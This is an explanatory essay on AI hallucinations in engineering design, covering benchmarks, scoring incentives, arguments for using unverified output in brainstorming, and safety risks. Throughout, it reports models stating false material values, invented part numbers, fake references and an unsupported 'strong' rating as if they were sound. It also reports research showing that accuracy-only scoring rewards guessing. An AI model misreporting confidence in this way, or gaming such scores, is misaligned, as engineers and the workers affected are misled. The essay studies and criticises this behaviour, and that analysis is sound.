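# Whether AI hallucinations help or endanger engineering design

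## What hallucinations are and how an engineering design is made

Generative models are AI systems that produce new text, images, shapes or other designs from patterns learned in data. The most familiar are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since these came into wide use in late 2022, engineers have tried them on tasks ranging from listing ideas to writing the code that draws a part. Some of the output is wrong, though it usually reads as well as the rest. Model output that is presented as sound but is false or unsupported is commonly called a hallucination.

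Engineers and researchers disagree about how much hallucinations matter. Early in a project, a design team wants many ideas and expects to discard most of them, so some researchers think an unchecked suggestion can be useful then, even if it is wrong. Others worry that the same fluent mistakes will later get into a stress calculation or a safety document. The two sides are often thinking of different kinds of output and different stages in a product's life.

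### A false number, a broken instruction and an untested idea

Suppose an engineer designing a wall bracket for a bicycle asks a language model for the alloy's yield strength, the stress at which the metal stays bent instead of springing back. The model may give a precise, believable answer that is wrong. In *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (2026), a model gave 320 megapascals (MPa) for an alloy whose reference value was 299 MPa. That is 7% too high, an error nobody would spot by eye.

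In the same benchmark, the model's error was much larger for fatigue life, the number of load cycles a part survives before it fails. At a stress of 200 MPa, the model estimated 3,000,000 cycles, while the reference was 740,000. For a machine part that takes ten cycles a minute, day and night, that is the difference between nearly seven months and a little over seven weeks. Letting the model search for data did not change this estimate, but at 450 MPa it moved the estimate from 150,000 cycles to 100,000, close to the reference of 106,000.

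Now suppose the bracket must weigh less than 400 grams, and the engineer puts that limit in the prompt. The model returns an aluminium arm 300 mm long, 60 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with a statement that it meets the limit. The arm has a volume of 180 cubic centimetres, and aluminium weighs 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, so the arm weighs 486 grams. The output contradicts the prompt, and the engineer can find the error with this simple calculation.

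Finally, the model generates a proposal to replace the screws with a patterned dry adhesive film that will hold the bicycle to painted plaster for ten years. Nobody has made this film, so the proposal is unverifiable output, meaning that existing evidence, such as handbooks and calculations, can neither confirm nor refute it. Whether it is also a hallucination depends on the wording. "This might work and would need a load test" is a suggestion, while "This holds for ten years" is a hallucination because it implies support that does not exist. It remains a hallucination even if somebody later makes the film and it holds.

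Researchers do not quite agree on how to label hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, as the heavy arm does, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality, as the yield strength does. *LLM Hallucinations*, in Communications of the ACM, uses "extrinsic" for anything the source material cannot verify, and Ariana Martino, a data scientist at Yext, points out there that such output can be true. The adhesive film is extrinsic in Martino's sense but not, so far as anyone can tell, in Kalai's. So a designer who praises hallucinations may not be praising false output.

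*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation, in which a model lacks the knowledge to answer and gives arbitrary answers that change when the user repeats the question. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Asking a question twice is therefore an easy check, but it doesn't catch errors that the model repeats every time.

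Models that generate shapes or molecules also make mistakes, often more visible ones. *Large Language Models in Mechanical Engineering* (2025), a review of 66 studies, mentions computer-aided design (CAD) models with floating components, wheels that lie flat and table legs in the wrong place. A generator that draws load-bearing parts as images can leave disconnected pieces of material, which carry no load. A molecule generator can give a carbon atom five bonds, one more than carbon normally forms. Software can catch faults like these by checking that the material is connected or by counting bonds.

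Some authors extend the word to cover this. *SCALAR* (2026) measures "structural hallucination" in models that handle the structures of materials. When the prompt contained no worked example, scores on familiar kinds of structure ranged from 0.135 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.763 for the much older Claude 3 Haiku (lower is better). The scoring software could not read 89% of the answers from one small model, Nemotron 3 Nano.

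### Why language models produce them

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It treats the probability of a whole text as a product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model until it assigns a high probability to real text. This procedure does not test whether a sentence is true.

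To choose the next token, the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes them more even. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025), in *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, gave a small open model the words "The elastic modulus of steel is" at temperature zero. The model correctly continued with 200 GPa, then went on to the modulus of concrete, which the prompt had not mentioned.

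In an invented example, the candidates for that modulus are 200, 70 (about right for aluminium) and 30 (concrete), with logits of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of $T=1$, the model outputs one of the two wrong values about 16% of the time. This falls to 2% at $T=0.5$ and rises to 37% at $T=2$. Designers sometimes raise the temperature to try to get more varied concepts. Lowering it does not eliminate hallucination, because if a wrong value has the highest logit, the model outputs that value every time at a temperature of zero.

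Wrong values get high logits partly for statistical reasons. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that cannot sort them well will also write invalid ones, at a rate they bound from below:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements the model misclassifies when researchers use it to sort valid statements from erroneous ones. The sets $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ hold the valid and the erroneous plausible statements, and $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. The bound matters where facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a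 pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

The elastic modulus of steel appears in many texts, but the yield strength of one casting alloy after a particular heat treatment may appear in only one data sheet. By this reasoning, that yield strength is the kind of number to distrust when a model supplies it. However, the bound applies only to pretrained models, before developers train them further or connect them to a search engine.

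That later training has reduced hallucination without ending it, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ points on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" even when $p$ is 0.05. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they end up favouring versions that guess. If a wrong answer instead loses $L$ points, a guess scores $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty.

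OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model is two points more accurate, but it scores 47 points lower when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones.

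Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive on four newer models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the argument. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two disagreed. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell from 37% to 34%, but the score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers doubled from 0.07 to 0.14. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this change. When the prompt stated a penalty of three points or more, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking step, which is worse than answering nothing. Kalai and colleagues note that the right penalty depends on the use, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

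This account fits the false yield strength better than the heavy arm, for which the prompt and the model's own dimensions held nearly all the information needed. The heavy arm looks more like a second kind of error that Kalai and colleagues discuss, in which the model is badly suited to the task. Their example is counting the letters in a word, which is awkward for a system that processes tokens.

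### How often current models hallucinate

A model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on what one counts. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of hard factual questions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 67, with 79% of its answers right. This implies that about 12% were wrong and about 9% were refusals or partial answers.

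The firm's "hallucination rate" is instead the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2, those figures imply a rate of somewhat more than half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, but a small model called LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, so a low rate does not indicate wide knowledge. An engineer who checks every figure will prefer the model that is right most often, while one who doesn't is better off with a model that declines to answer instead of guessing.

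Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the first version, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and the new version is harder because the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Results from longer conversations are less encouraging. *HalluHard* (2026) used 950 of them, on law, medicine, research and coding, and found that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Neither benchmark includes design tasks.

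### From requirements to use

In *Generative large language models in engineering design*, Chiarello, Barandoni and colleagues (2024) divide design into problem definition, conceptual design, embodiment design and detailed design. Verification and use come after. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 15,355 design research papers for tasks that a language model could take on, and 7,034 of the papers contained at least one. Evaluation tasks, such as assessing or solving, appeared in 43% of all the papers, and generation tasks in only 18%. These counts show where models might be useful, not where engineers use them. *Large Language Models in Mechanical Engineering* is a better guide to actual use, and it found applications concentrated in the early stages, in conceptual design and in generating CAD models. Over two thirds of the studies it covers date from 2024, so it may well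 miss newer uses in later stages.

The bicycle bracket goes through all of these stages. During problem definition, the team decides what the product must do. The bracket must hold a 16 kg bicycle, weigh less than 400 grams, and bear twice the expected load without bending permanently. Language models can help by extracting customers' needs from reviews or drafting a questionnaire, but a model might hallucinate a need that no customer has.

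In ideation, which corresponds to conceptual design, the team collects many candidate concepts, such as a hook for the front wheel, an arm under the frame, a strap from the ceiling and the adhesive film. Somebody then quickly judges which ones deserve further work, a step called screening. Models both propose concepts and help to compare them. No dimensions exist yet, so a bad idea wastes little more than the time it takes to read and reject it.

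The team picks the arm and, in embodiment design, turns it into a rough layout with a wall plate, two screws and aluminium as the material. *Large Language Models in Mechanical Engineering* describes how Makatura and colleagues had GPT-4 turn a plain request, such as one for a sturdy pipe bracket, into a script that generates the three-dimensional shape.

Detailed design fixes the dimensions, materials, loads and components. Thinning the arm from 10 mm to 5 mm brings its weight down to 243 grams, which solves the weight problem. The bicycle hangs 250 mm from the wall and pulls down with 157 newtons, so the bending moment is 39,250 newton-millimetres. For a flat bar of width $b$ and thickness $h$, the highest stress is

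$$\sigma = \frac{6M}{bh^2} = \frac{6 \times 39{,}250}{60 \times 5^2} = 157\ \text{MPa}$$

With the yield strength of 320 MPa that the model gave for the alloy in the materials benchmark, the arm can take 2.04 times its load and passes. With the true value of 299 MPa, it can take 1.90 times its load and fails. The 7% error reverses the decision even though the rest of the calculation is correct. Models are already used at this stage for tasks such as estimating cost and writing up procedures. Artificial Analysis also runs a test in which AI agents read project files, such as architectural drawings and engineering schematics, and produce the documents a professional would.

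Verification means checking that the design meets its requirements, by calculation, simulation, test or independent review. For the bracket, a second engineer might look up the yield strength in the supplier's certificate and hang 32 kg from a prototype. Comparing the design with a model answer would not verify it, because many different brackets would be acceptable.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built on this principle, with 101 design tasks from nine fields of engineering. Software scores each proposed design against the stated requirements, often by simulating it. The best model, o3, met all the requirements in 34% of attempts. No model scored above 29% on mechanical systems, and none passed any of the analog circuit tasks. The tested models are all well over a year old, so these percentages are out of date. The method is still sound because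 a persuasive explanation doesn't improve a design's score in a simulation.

Then the bracket goes on sale. Some buyers hang a 25 kg electric bicycle on it, others screw it into crumbling plaster, and their complaints become requirements for the next version. An engineer could change the thickness of the arm in a minute while the bracket was still a drawing, but changing it once ten thousand brackets are on people's walls requires a recall.

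## The case for using unverified output to find ideas

Most people who defend unverified output defend it as a way to find ideas. Some defend the randomness with which a model picks its words, and others defend descriptions of things nobody has built yet. All of them rule out certain uses.

### What the defenders mean by a useful hallucination

Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), of TU Braunschweig, make the widest claim in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, where they call hallucination "a feature rather than a bug". They use the word for any output that results from not always choosing the most probable token. Choosing the most probable token minimizes the chance of error at each step, provided the model's probabilities are good. Practical systems nevertheless discard the least likely tokens and draw at random from the rest. Top-k filtering, for instance, keeps only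 the k most probable tokens.

The best evidence from Fingscheidt and colleagues comes from video. They built a generator of driving scenes, gave it two frames of a street and varied k. At k = 1, the setting with the least expected error, the picture froze after four frames. At k = 50, a crossing car turned left and then vanished. At k = 200, a pedestrian with a backpack crossed the road, and at k = 500, a pedestrian walked a horse onto the crossing and mounted it there. In another run at k = 200, the car stopped just behind the one in front, or perhaps hit it. Developers of self-driving cars need rare scenes like that for testing. Later in the same run, a thin skyscraper on the horizon turned into a pole. Fingscheidt and colleagues don't count impossible scenes like this as useful.

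They also exclude questions of fact. They asked a small Llama 3 model which river flows through Braunschweig (it is the Oker) and tightened the filter twice. The model first answered "Ocker", which is not a river, then the Oste, which flows elsewhere, and finally the Oder, immediately adding that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. Fingscheidt and colleagues see a trend towards truthfulness here, which seems generous because all three answers are wrong and reducing the randomness did not produce the correct one.

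Most of what they defend is not hallucination in the narrower sense of the word. The video model's task was not to report what really happened on that street, so a pedestrian with a horse is not a false answer.

Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, come closer to engineering. They define a valuable hallucination as a proposition that is "realizable" but "non-realistic", meaning that it describes something that does not exist now but that somebody could make. Their example is drawings for a building that has not been built but could be. The adhesive film for the bicycle bracket would also qualify if somebody can make it, but nobody knows that when the model proposes it. Chen and Wang have human raters decide what qualifies and admit that this is subjective.

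In another of their examples, a user asked ChatGLM to explain "CCCC formulas", and it described formulas for "Concentration, Composition, Cross-Interaction, and Curvature" that predict how mixtures behave. The scientific literature contains no such formulas. Chen and Wang count even this answer as valuable because it could inspire research in thermodynamics or chemical engineering. It might, but an engineer who needed a formula to use would have wasted time looking for it.

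Chen and Wang rank an answer without hallucinations first, a valuable hallucination second and any other hallucination last. In their experiment, the model Qwen2.5 answered 450 questions twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for its reasoning, its confidence and supporting information. The second prompt cut the number of hallucinations from 124 to 101. They judged eight hallucinations valuable each time, so the valuable share rose from 6.45% to 7.92% only because the total fell. The model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with the soundness of its answers (0.009), so it would be useless for picking out the good ones. Chen and Wang add that the value for engineering design still needs validation, and that plausible but misleading answers could be risky in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

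The most detailed proposal for engineers is Galitsky (2026), in *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, a paper for an AAAI symposium. Galitsky would keep hallucinations but treat each one as a hypothesis, never as a fact. Abduction is reasoning from something one wants to explain back to assumptions that would explain it. In design, the thing to explain is the behaviour the engineer wants, and the assumptions are features of the product. Galitsky calls a set of features $H$ an invention if it meets three conditions:

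$$T \cup H \models O, \qquad T \cup H \cup IC \not\models \bot, \qquad H \not\subseteq \text{known standard design}$$

Here $T$ is the background knowledge, $O$ is the desired behaviour and $IC$ is a list of constraints, such as conservation of energy and safety limits. In words, the features must produce the behaviour, contradict none of the constraints, and include something beyond the standard design.

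Galitsky illustrates this with a fixed-bed reactor, a vessel packed with catalyst through which the reacting chemicals flow. An engineer asks a language model whether such a reactor could regulate its own temperature without a control loop. The model generates an answer in which an "internal oscillatory catalytic feedback mechanism" makes hot spots move along the bed, which steadies the overall temperature. This mechanism has no basis in reactor engineering. The engineer then asks the more modest question of whether differences in the catalyst along the bed could damp the temperature swings.

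The method then lists candidate features: a graded catalyst, whose activity varies along the bed; inserts that conduct heat well; a feed that enters in stages; active cooling; and the hallucinated mechanism. The rules eliminate active cooling because it is not passive, and the hallucinated mechanism because no accepted theory supports it. The method selects the graded catalyst combined with the inserts. Galitsky writes that the final design "does not realize the hallucinated mechanism itself".

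This example fairly illustrates how a wrong answer can lead to a useful idea, but it's weak evidence that the wrong answer was needed. The graded catalyst and the inserts were on the list from the start, so the solver would pick the same pair if someone deleted the hallucination. The hallucination could only have helped by making the engineer think of the other items, and a plain request for passive ways to regulate a reactor might have done that too.

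Galitsky also tested the method on 30 questions designed to elicit plausible but wrong explanations from a model, and measured how many hallucinated answers led to a feasible and non-trivial invention. The language model alone achieved 6%, compared with 16% when software filtered its answers against the constraints and 39% with the full method, which also generates rival explanations. The paper describes the last step as nearly a fourfold gain, but an increase from 16% to 39% is about 2.4 times. "Feasible" here means that evaluators judged the invention consistent with the written constraints, a much lower standard than a working reactor. Galitsky acknowledges that the sample is small and that the method needs expert oversight and complete, written background knowledge.

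### Provocation before language models

Long before chatbots, designers used outlandish suggestions to get people thinking. In the 1950s Alex Osborn, who introduced brainstorming, advised groups to welcome "wild ideas" and to put off judging them. Those groups knew the ideas were wild, though, whereas a hallucination looks like information.

In *Designing in the Dark*, published in Architect Magazine, the architect Blaine Brownell describes asking ChatGPT for recent examples of smart materials, with references. It gave him several, attributed to laboratories he knew, but all of them were fake. One was "Wood That Breathes Color", a composite supposedly developed at ETH Zurich that shimmers in different colours as the humidity changes. ETH Zurich does study wood that responds to humidity, and another institution makes films with structural colour, but nobody had combined the two, and Brownell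 asked why somebody shouldn't.

The false part of that answer was the claim that a team had already made the material. The suggestion is just as useful without the claim, and Brownell would have spent less time on it. He later asked ChatGPT directly for opportunities that researchers were overlooking. That prompt asked for speculation and did not depend on a fake reference. ChatGPT's suggestions included a laminate that gets its hue from structural colour and controls sunlight with an electrically switched tint. Brownell notes that any such idea would still need testing for feasibility, performance, safety and marketability, and that many would go no further.

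Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tried several provocations on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when asking it to invent products for college students that could sell for under $50. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the descriptions, so a higher score means more varied ideas. GPT-4o scored 0.679 without any provocation, compared with 0.773 for a set of student ideas.

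The instruction closest to Osborn's advice, to make each idea bolder and then bolder again, lowered diversity to 0.575 because many of the ideas converged on the same features, scents in particular. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt had almost no effect (0.686). Random design constraints, such as a demand that the product fold flat into an envelope, raised diversity to 0.735. Invented personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised it to 0.757. Provocations seem to help when they change the problem the model is solving, while randomness alone seems to do little. These scores measure only how much the ideas differ, not how good they are.

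### Why variance helps when only the best idea counts

The strongest argument for unverified output goes back to *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, a 2010 study of brainstorming by Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich that predates language models. They argue that while a manufacturer wants every unit to be good, a team looking for a new product would rather have "99 bad ideas and 1 outstanding idea" than 100 merely good ones, because it will develop only one or a few. The argument therefore does not depend on any particular hallucination being clever. The quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, their average quality, how much the quality varies, and how well the team can tell good ideas from bad.

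Thirteen years later, *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) applied the argument to GPT-4. Three of its four authors had also worked on the earlier paper. A model that produces ideas quickly and without much judgement looks like a good source for anyone who wants many varied ideas. According to the 2023 paper, "hallucinations and inconsistent behavior" increase the variability in quality, which on average improves the best ideas. *Managing Innovation with Gen AI* (2024), from the Mack Institute, the Wharton School's innovation centre, presents this as turning hallucination "from a bug to a feature". The method was to generate many ideas and judge them later.

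A little statistics shows what the argument promises. Suppose the qualities of $n$ ideas are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected quality of the best one is then

$$E[\text{best of } n] = m + s\,e(n)$$

where $e(n)$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for a single idea, about 1.54 for ten ideas and about 2.51 for a hundred. Girotra and colleagues proved similar results for a different family of distributions.

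Terwiesch and colleagues say that in innovation "variance is your friend", and an invented example of two sources of bracket concepts shows what this means. Source A is a cautious engineer whose ideas have a mean quality of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Source B is an erratic model with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If the team asks for one idea, A is the better choice. Once each source supplies four ideas, B's best idea is expected to be better than A's. With 100 ideas each, the expected best is 8.5 for A and 10.0 for B, even though B's typical idea is worse.

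However, the variance that hallucinations add helps the search only if some of the errors score higher than the ideas they replace. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so widening it produces more excellent ideas as well as more terrible ones. Suppose instead that a fault in source A replaces half of its 100 ideas with nonsense worth 0. The standard deviation triples, to about 3.1, but the expected score of the best idea falls from 8.5 to about 8.2, because only 50 real ideas remain. A made-up yield strength also adds variance, but it is unlikely to lead to a better bracket.

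The ideas must also be nearly independent. If the qualities of B's ideas all correlate with one another at 0.5, the spread among them is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.5}$, and the expected best of 100 drops from 10.0 to 8.5, which erases B's advantage over A. This is a realistic worry, because GPT-4's product ideas were much more alike than the students' in the 2026 study, with an average text similarity of at least 0.41, compared with 0.22. Similar text need not mean similar quality, but Girotra and colleagues expected ideas that address the same need or use the same solution to be about equally good.

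Finally, the formula assumes that a source's ideas do not get worse as the list gets longer. This seems to hold for people. According to *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, earlier research found that ideas 2,901 to 3,000 in a series have the same distribution of quality as the first hundred.

The group compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4. Half of GPT-4's ideas came from a prompt that included examples of successful ideas. College-age Americans then said how likely they were to buy each product. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas, and the students produced the other five. This is impressive for a model that was already old when the 2026 paper appeared.

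It is weak evidence for the hallucination argument, though. The 2023 abstract reports that GPT-4's ideas varied more in quality, and *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* attributes that variance to the models' "lack of judgment" in its conclusion. The 2026 paper, however, describes the standard deviations as comparable. GPT-4 won because its ideas had a higher average purchase probability, at 46.4% for the plain prompt and 49.3% for the prompt with examples, against 40.4% for the students. In the formula, the model had a larger $m$ and about the same $s$. Purchase probability is also a limited measure of quality for engineers, because a shopper's wish to buy a product doesn't show that it would work.

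### How a poor screen changes the result

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the team recognizes the best idea when it sees it. In practice somebody gives every idea a score and picks the highest. Suppose that the scores also follow a normal distribution and correlate with true quality at $r$, where 1 is a perfect screen and 0 is a lottery. An idea whose score lies $z$ standard deviations above average is then worth $m + r\,s\,z$ on average. The top score among $n$ ideas lies about $e(n)$ standard deviations above average, so the expected quality of the chosen idea is

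$$E[\text{chosen idea}] = m + r\,s\,e(n)$$

For the two sources of bracket concepts, this gives:

| Ideas from each source | Correlation $r$ | Chosen idea from A | Chosen idea from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

B's mean is one point lower and its standard deviation one point larger, so it wins only when $r \times e(n)$ exceeds 1. That requires a correlation above about 0.65 with ten ideas, 0.40 with 100, and 0.31 with a thousand, so generating more ideas helps less than judging them better.

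The 2010 experiment suggests that people can fall well below these thresholds. Girotra and colleagues had 44 students, most of them in engineering or business, invent sports products and household products in groups of four. Each group worked together for 30 minutes on one task, and its members worked alone for the first ten minutes of the other. The groups then ranked their own five best ideas, and a separate panel of 41 MBA students rated the business value of every idea from 1 to 10.

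When members worked alone first, groups produced about 28 ideas instead of 12, and the five that the panel rated highest averaged 6.03 instead of 5.18. Most of this advantage disappeared when the groups chose the best ideas themselves. The five they picked after working alone first averaged 4.63, slightly below the 4.79 average for all the ideas they had produced that way, so they chose about as well as if they had picked at random. The correlation between the groups' rankings and the independent ratings was only 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the working method and the measure of quality.

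If a team screened the bracket concepts with a correlation of 0.16, its choice from 100 ideas would be worth 6.4 with source A and 5.8 with source B. Source B would need billions of ideas to reach 6.4.

That is probably too pessimistic for an engineering team. The students had five minutes and were judging their own work, which Girotra and colleagues suggest may have clouded their judgement. A fresh reviewer with a calculator can do better on many questions. For example, the 486-gram bracket arm exceeds its 400-gram limit, and screening for faults like that can be close to perfect.

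The adhesive film is harder to screen, because a reviewer can only guess whether it would hold. Chen and Wang value proposals of this kind most, but a quick screen is least reliable on them. Galitsky's constraints are stricter, but they can also exclude good ideas. In the reactor example, a mechanism is rejected because no accepted theory supports it, and the same rule would exclude one that works but that nobody has explained yet. A team that wants truly new ideas therefore has to test some unsupported ones.

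How many unverified ideas a team can let through depends on how much time and money it takes to test them. Terwiesch and colleagues argue that an idea can never have negative value because it can always be discarded. This is nearly true of an idea that is only a sentence on a list. Even so, their survey needed about 20 people to rate each of the 400 ideas, or roughly 8,000 ratings, for products that a student could judge from a short description. They also note that a great idea is worth nothing if the team develops a mediocre one instead, and they leave the study of selection to future research.

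For the bracket, going from ten of B's concepts to 100 raises the expected best from 8.1 to 10.0 with a perfect screen. If a reviewer needs two minutes per concept, screening the extra 90 takes three hours, which is well worth it. If the only reliable screen is to build each bracket and load it for a day, it takes 90 working days. A quick but unreliable screen also wastes time, because a bad concept that passes will take up weeks of embodiment and detailed design before anyone finds the fault. The search argument is sound only if a team can reject bad ideas quickly and reliably. Otherwise, the extra variance is no longer an advantage, and the team would do better with source A.

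## The case that plausible errors make the output dangerous

The case against unverified output mostly concerns the stages after ideation, when a team calculates loads, orders parts and writes instructions, and people act on what the model wrote. Engineers worry most about plausible errors, which look competent enough to pass a casual review.

Many who make this case are responsible for other people's safety. Pullon (2025) is a process safety engineer, whose job is to prevent accidents such as leaks and explosions in chemical plants. In *The Romance of Engineering in the Age of AI*, Pullon warns that AI output can reinforce blind spots because it reflects what is popular in the data, and that over-dependence weakens an engineer's critical thinking. Structural engineers discussed the safety risks at a roundtable in June 2025, which Jones (2025) summarized in *Roundtable*. Britain's building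 services engineers have published a position statement on risks and safeguards, as Traviss (2026) reports in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*. These engineers object to unchecked output rather than to the tools themselves. Both groups also considered the opportunities, and Pullon wants engineers to keep using AI as an instrument and to check its results against authoritative sources.

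### Why one wrong value can be enough

A brainstorm needs one good idea, whereas a calculation needs every value in it to be right. Suppose each of $n$ ideas has a probability $q$ of being good, each of $n$ values has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and all of them are independent. Then

$$P(\text{at least one good idea}) = 1-(1-q)^n, \qquad P(\text{no wrong value}) = (1-p)^n$$

A list of 20 ideas, each with a 10% chance of being good, will include at least one good idea 88% of the time. But if a calculation uses 20 values and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, all of them will be right only 12% of the time. Even at an error rate of 2%, a third of such calculations will contain a wrong value. To be 99% sure that all 20 values are right, a team would need an error rate of about one in 2,000.

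Engineers build in margins, so some wrong values don't matter. The 7% error in yield strength makes the bicycle bracket miss its requirement, but the bracket still holds an ordinary bicycle. Even the bracket's margin of two, however, would not cover the error in fatigue life from the same benchmark. An engineer who scheduled a replacement at half the model's estimate would leave the part in service for 1,500,000 cycles, about twice its reference life. An error that falls within the margin still uses up protection that the designer meant for a heavier bicycle or a bad batch of metal, and nobody knows that this protection is gone.

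Many ordinary mistakes are easy to spot because a unit is missing or a size is absurd, but a fluent error may not be. A workshop report from the Hazards Forum notes that algorithms with few training samples can be "highly confident and very wrong". Safety guidance from Michigan Technological University describes the most dangerous drafts of written procedures as 80% correct and entirely confident, but missing the precise controls that keep people alive.

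An exchange in Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2023), *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?*, shows how hard such an error can be to see. They asked GPT-4 for the centre of mass of a table with four legs. GPT-4 defined its symbols and gave the masses correctly, but it put the centre of the tabletop at a height of half the tabletop's thickness, as if the top were lying on the floor. For a top 1 cm thick on legs 3 cm high, that is 0.5 cm above the floor instead of 3.5 cm. In their caption, Makatura and colleagues credit GPT-4 with a formula for measuring stability, and the only problem they mention is that the mathematics software had trouble minimizing it. In a related exchange, GPT-4 recommended the longest legs allowed, claiming they would lower the table's centre of mass, although longer legs raise it.

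Later design work then builds on the error. Makatura and colleagues also had GPT-4 evaluate a wooden cabinet they had designed with its help. GPT-4 failed to compute an appropriate strength but still classified the cabinet as "strong", far stronger than a typical office cabinet. A colleague who reads only the word "strong" cannot check it by recalculating, as they could with a load in pounds.

The people harmed by an error are often not the ones who chose to use the model. A team that pursues a bad concept for a week loses its own time. But a lockout procedure tells maintenance workers how to cut off a machine's energy before they reach into it, and if a step is missing, one of them can lose a hand. That worker may not know that a model wrote the procedure. The freedom to discard bad ideas protects the team but not the worker, who has only one procedure and is supposed to follow it.

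### Errors in parts, code and specifications

The kind of error changes as a design becomes more concrete. In *Interaction Design with Generative AI* (Muehlhaus and Steimle, 2024), ten students spent eight weeks using generative models to help design a wearable device that gives virtual-reality gamers a sense of touch. Early on, the students struggled with stereotyped users and scenarios. Later they had trouble with technical information and with getting designs that would work. The later errors are more serious because a wrong technical detail can stop the device from working, whereas a stereotyped user makes for a dull concept.

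In 2023, Makatura and colleagues documented invented components in the output of now-outdated versions of GPT-4. GPT-4 gave them a complete and accurate list of the kinds of part a small drone needs, but when they asked for manufacturers and models, four of the ten parts had major errors. Two were not made by the manufacturer GPT-4 named, one was already included in another part, and one was a radio transmitter that GPT-4 had listed as a transmitter and receiver. The team corrected the list, ordered the parts and built a working drone. Looking up a product is easy, and doing so caught these errors before they did any damage.

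GPT-4 recommended five parts from the hardware supplier McMaster-Carr for a home carbonation system, but got four of the part numbers wrong. Its descriptions were detailed enough to identify a single part in the catalogue, except for the regulator, where two parts matched. An engineer who reviewed the descriptions would have found them competent, but a purchasing department that ordered by the four wrong numbers would have received the wrong parts or nothing. By luck, the one correct number was for the pressure-relief valve, which keeps the system from bursting. A current model that can search the catalogue should do much better.

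GPT-4 also made mistakes when it turned the cabinet into patterns for a laser cutter. It confused the depth of the cabinet with the thickness of its boards, which made the side boards far too thin, and it made the back boards too short. Human experts pointed out the problems, and GPT-4 produced correct files after another round. Anyone who tried to assemble the first version would have noticed at once, so these errors were wasteful but not very dangerous.

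Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) found both obvious and hidden errors in AI-generated car software. For *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, they asked models for a program that turns off the windshield wipers when the hood is open. The program had to read and control parts of the car through a standard list of named signals. With a one-line prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all used signals that don't exist.

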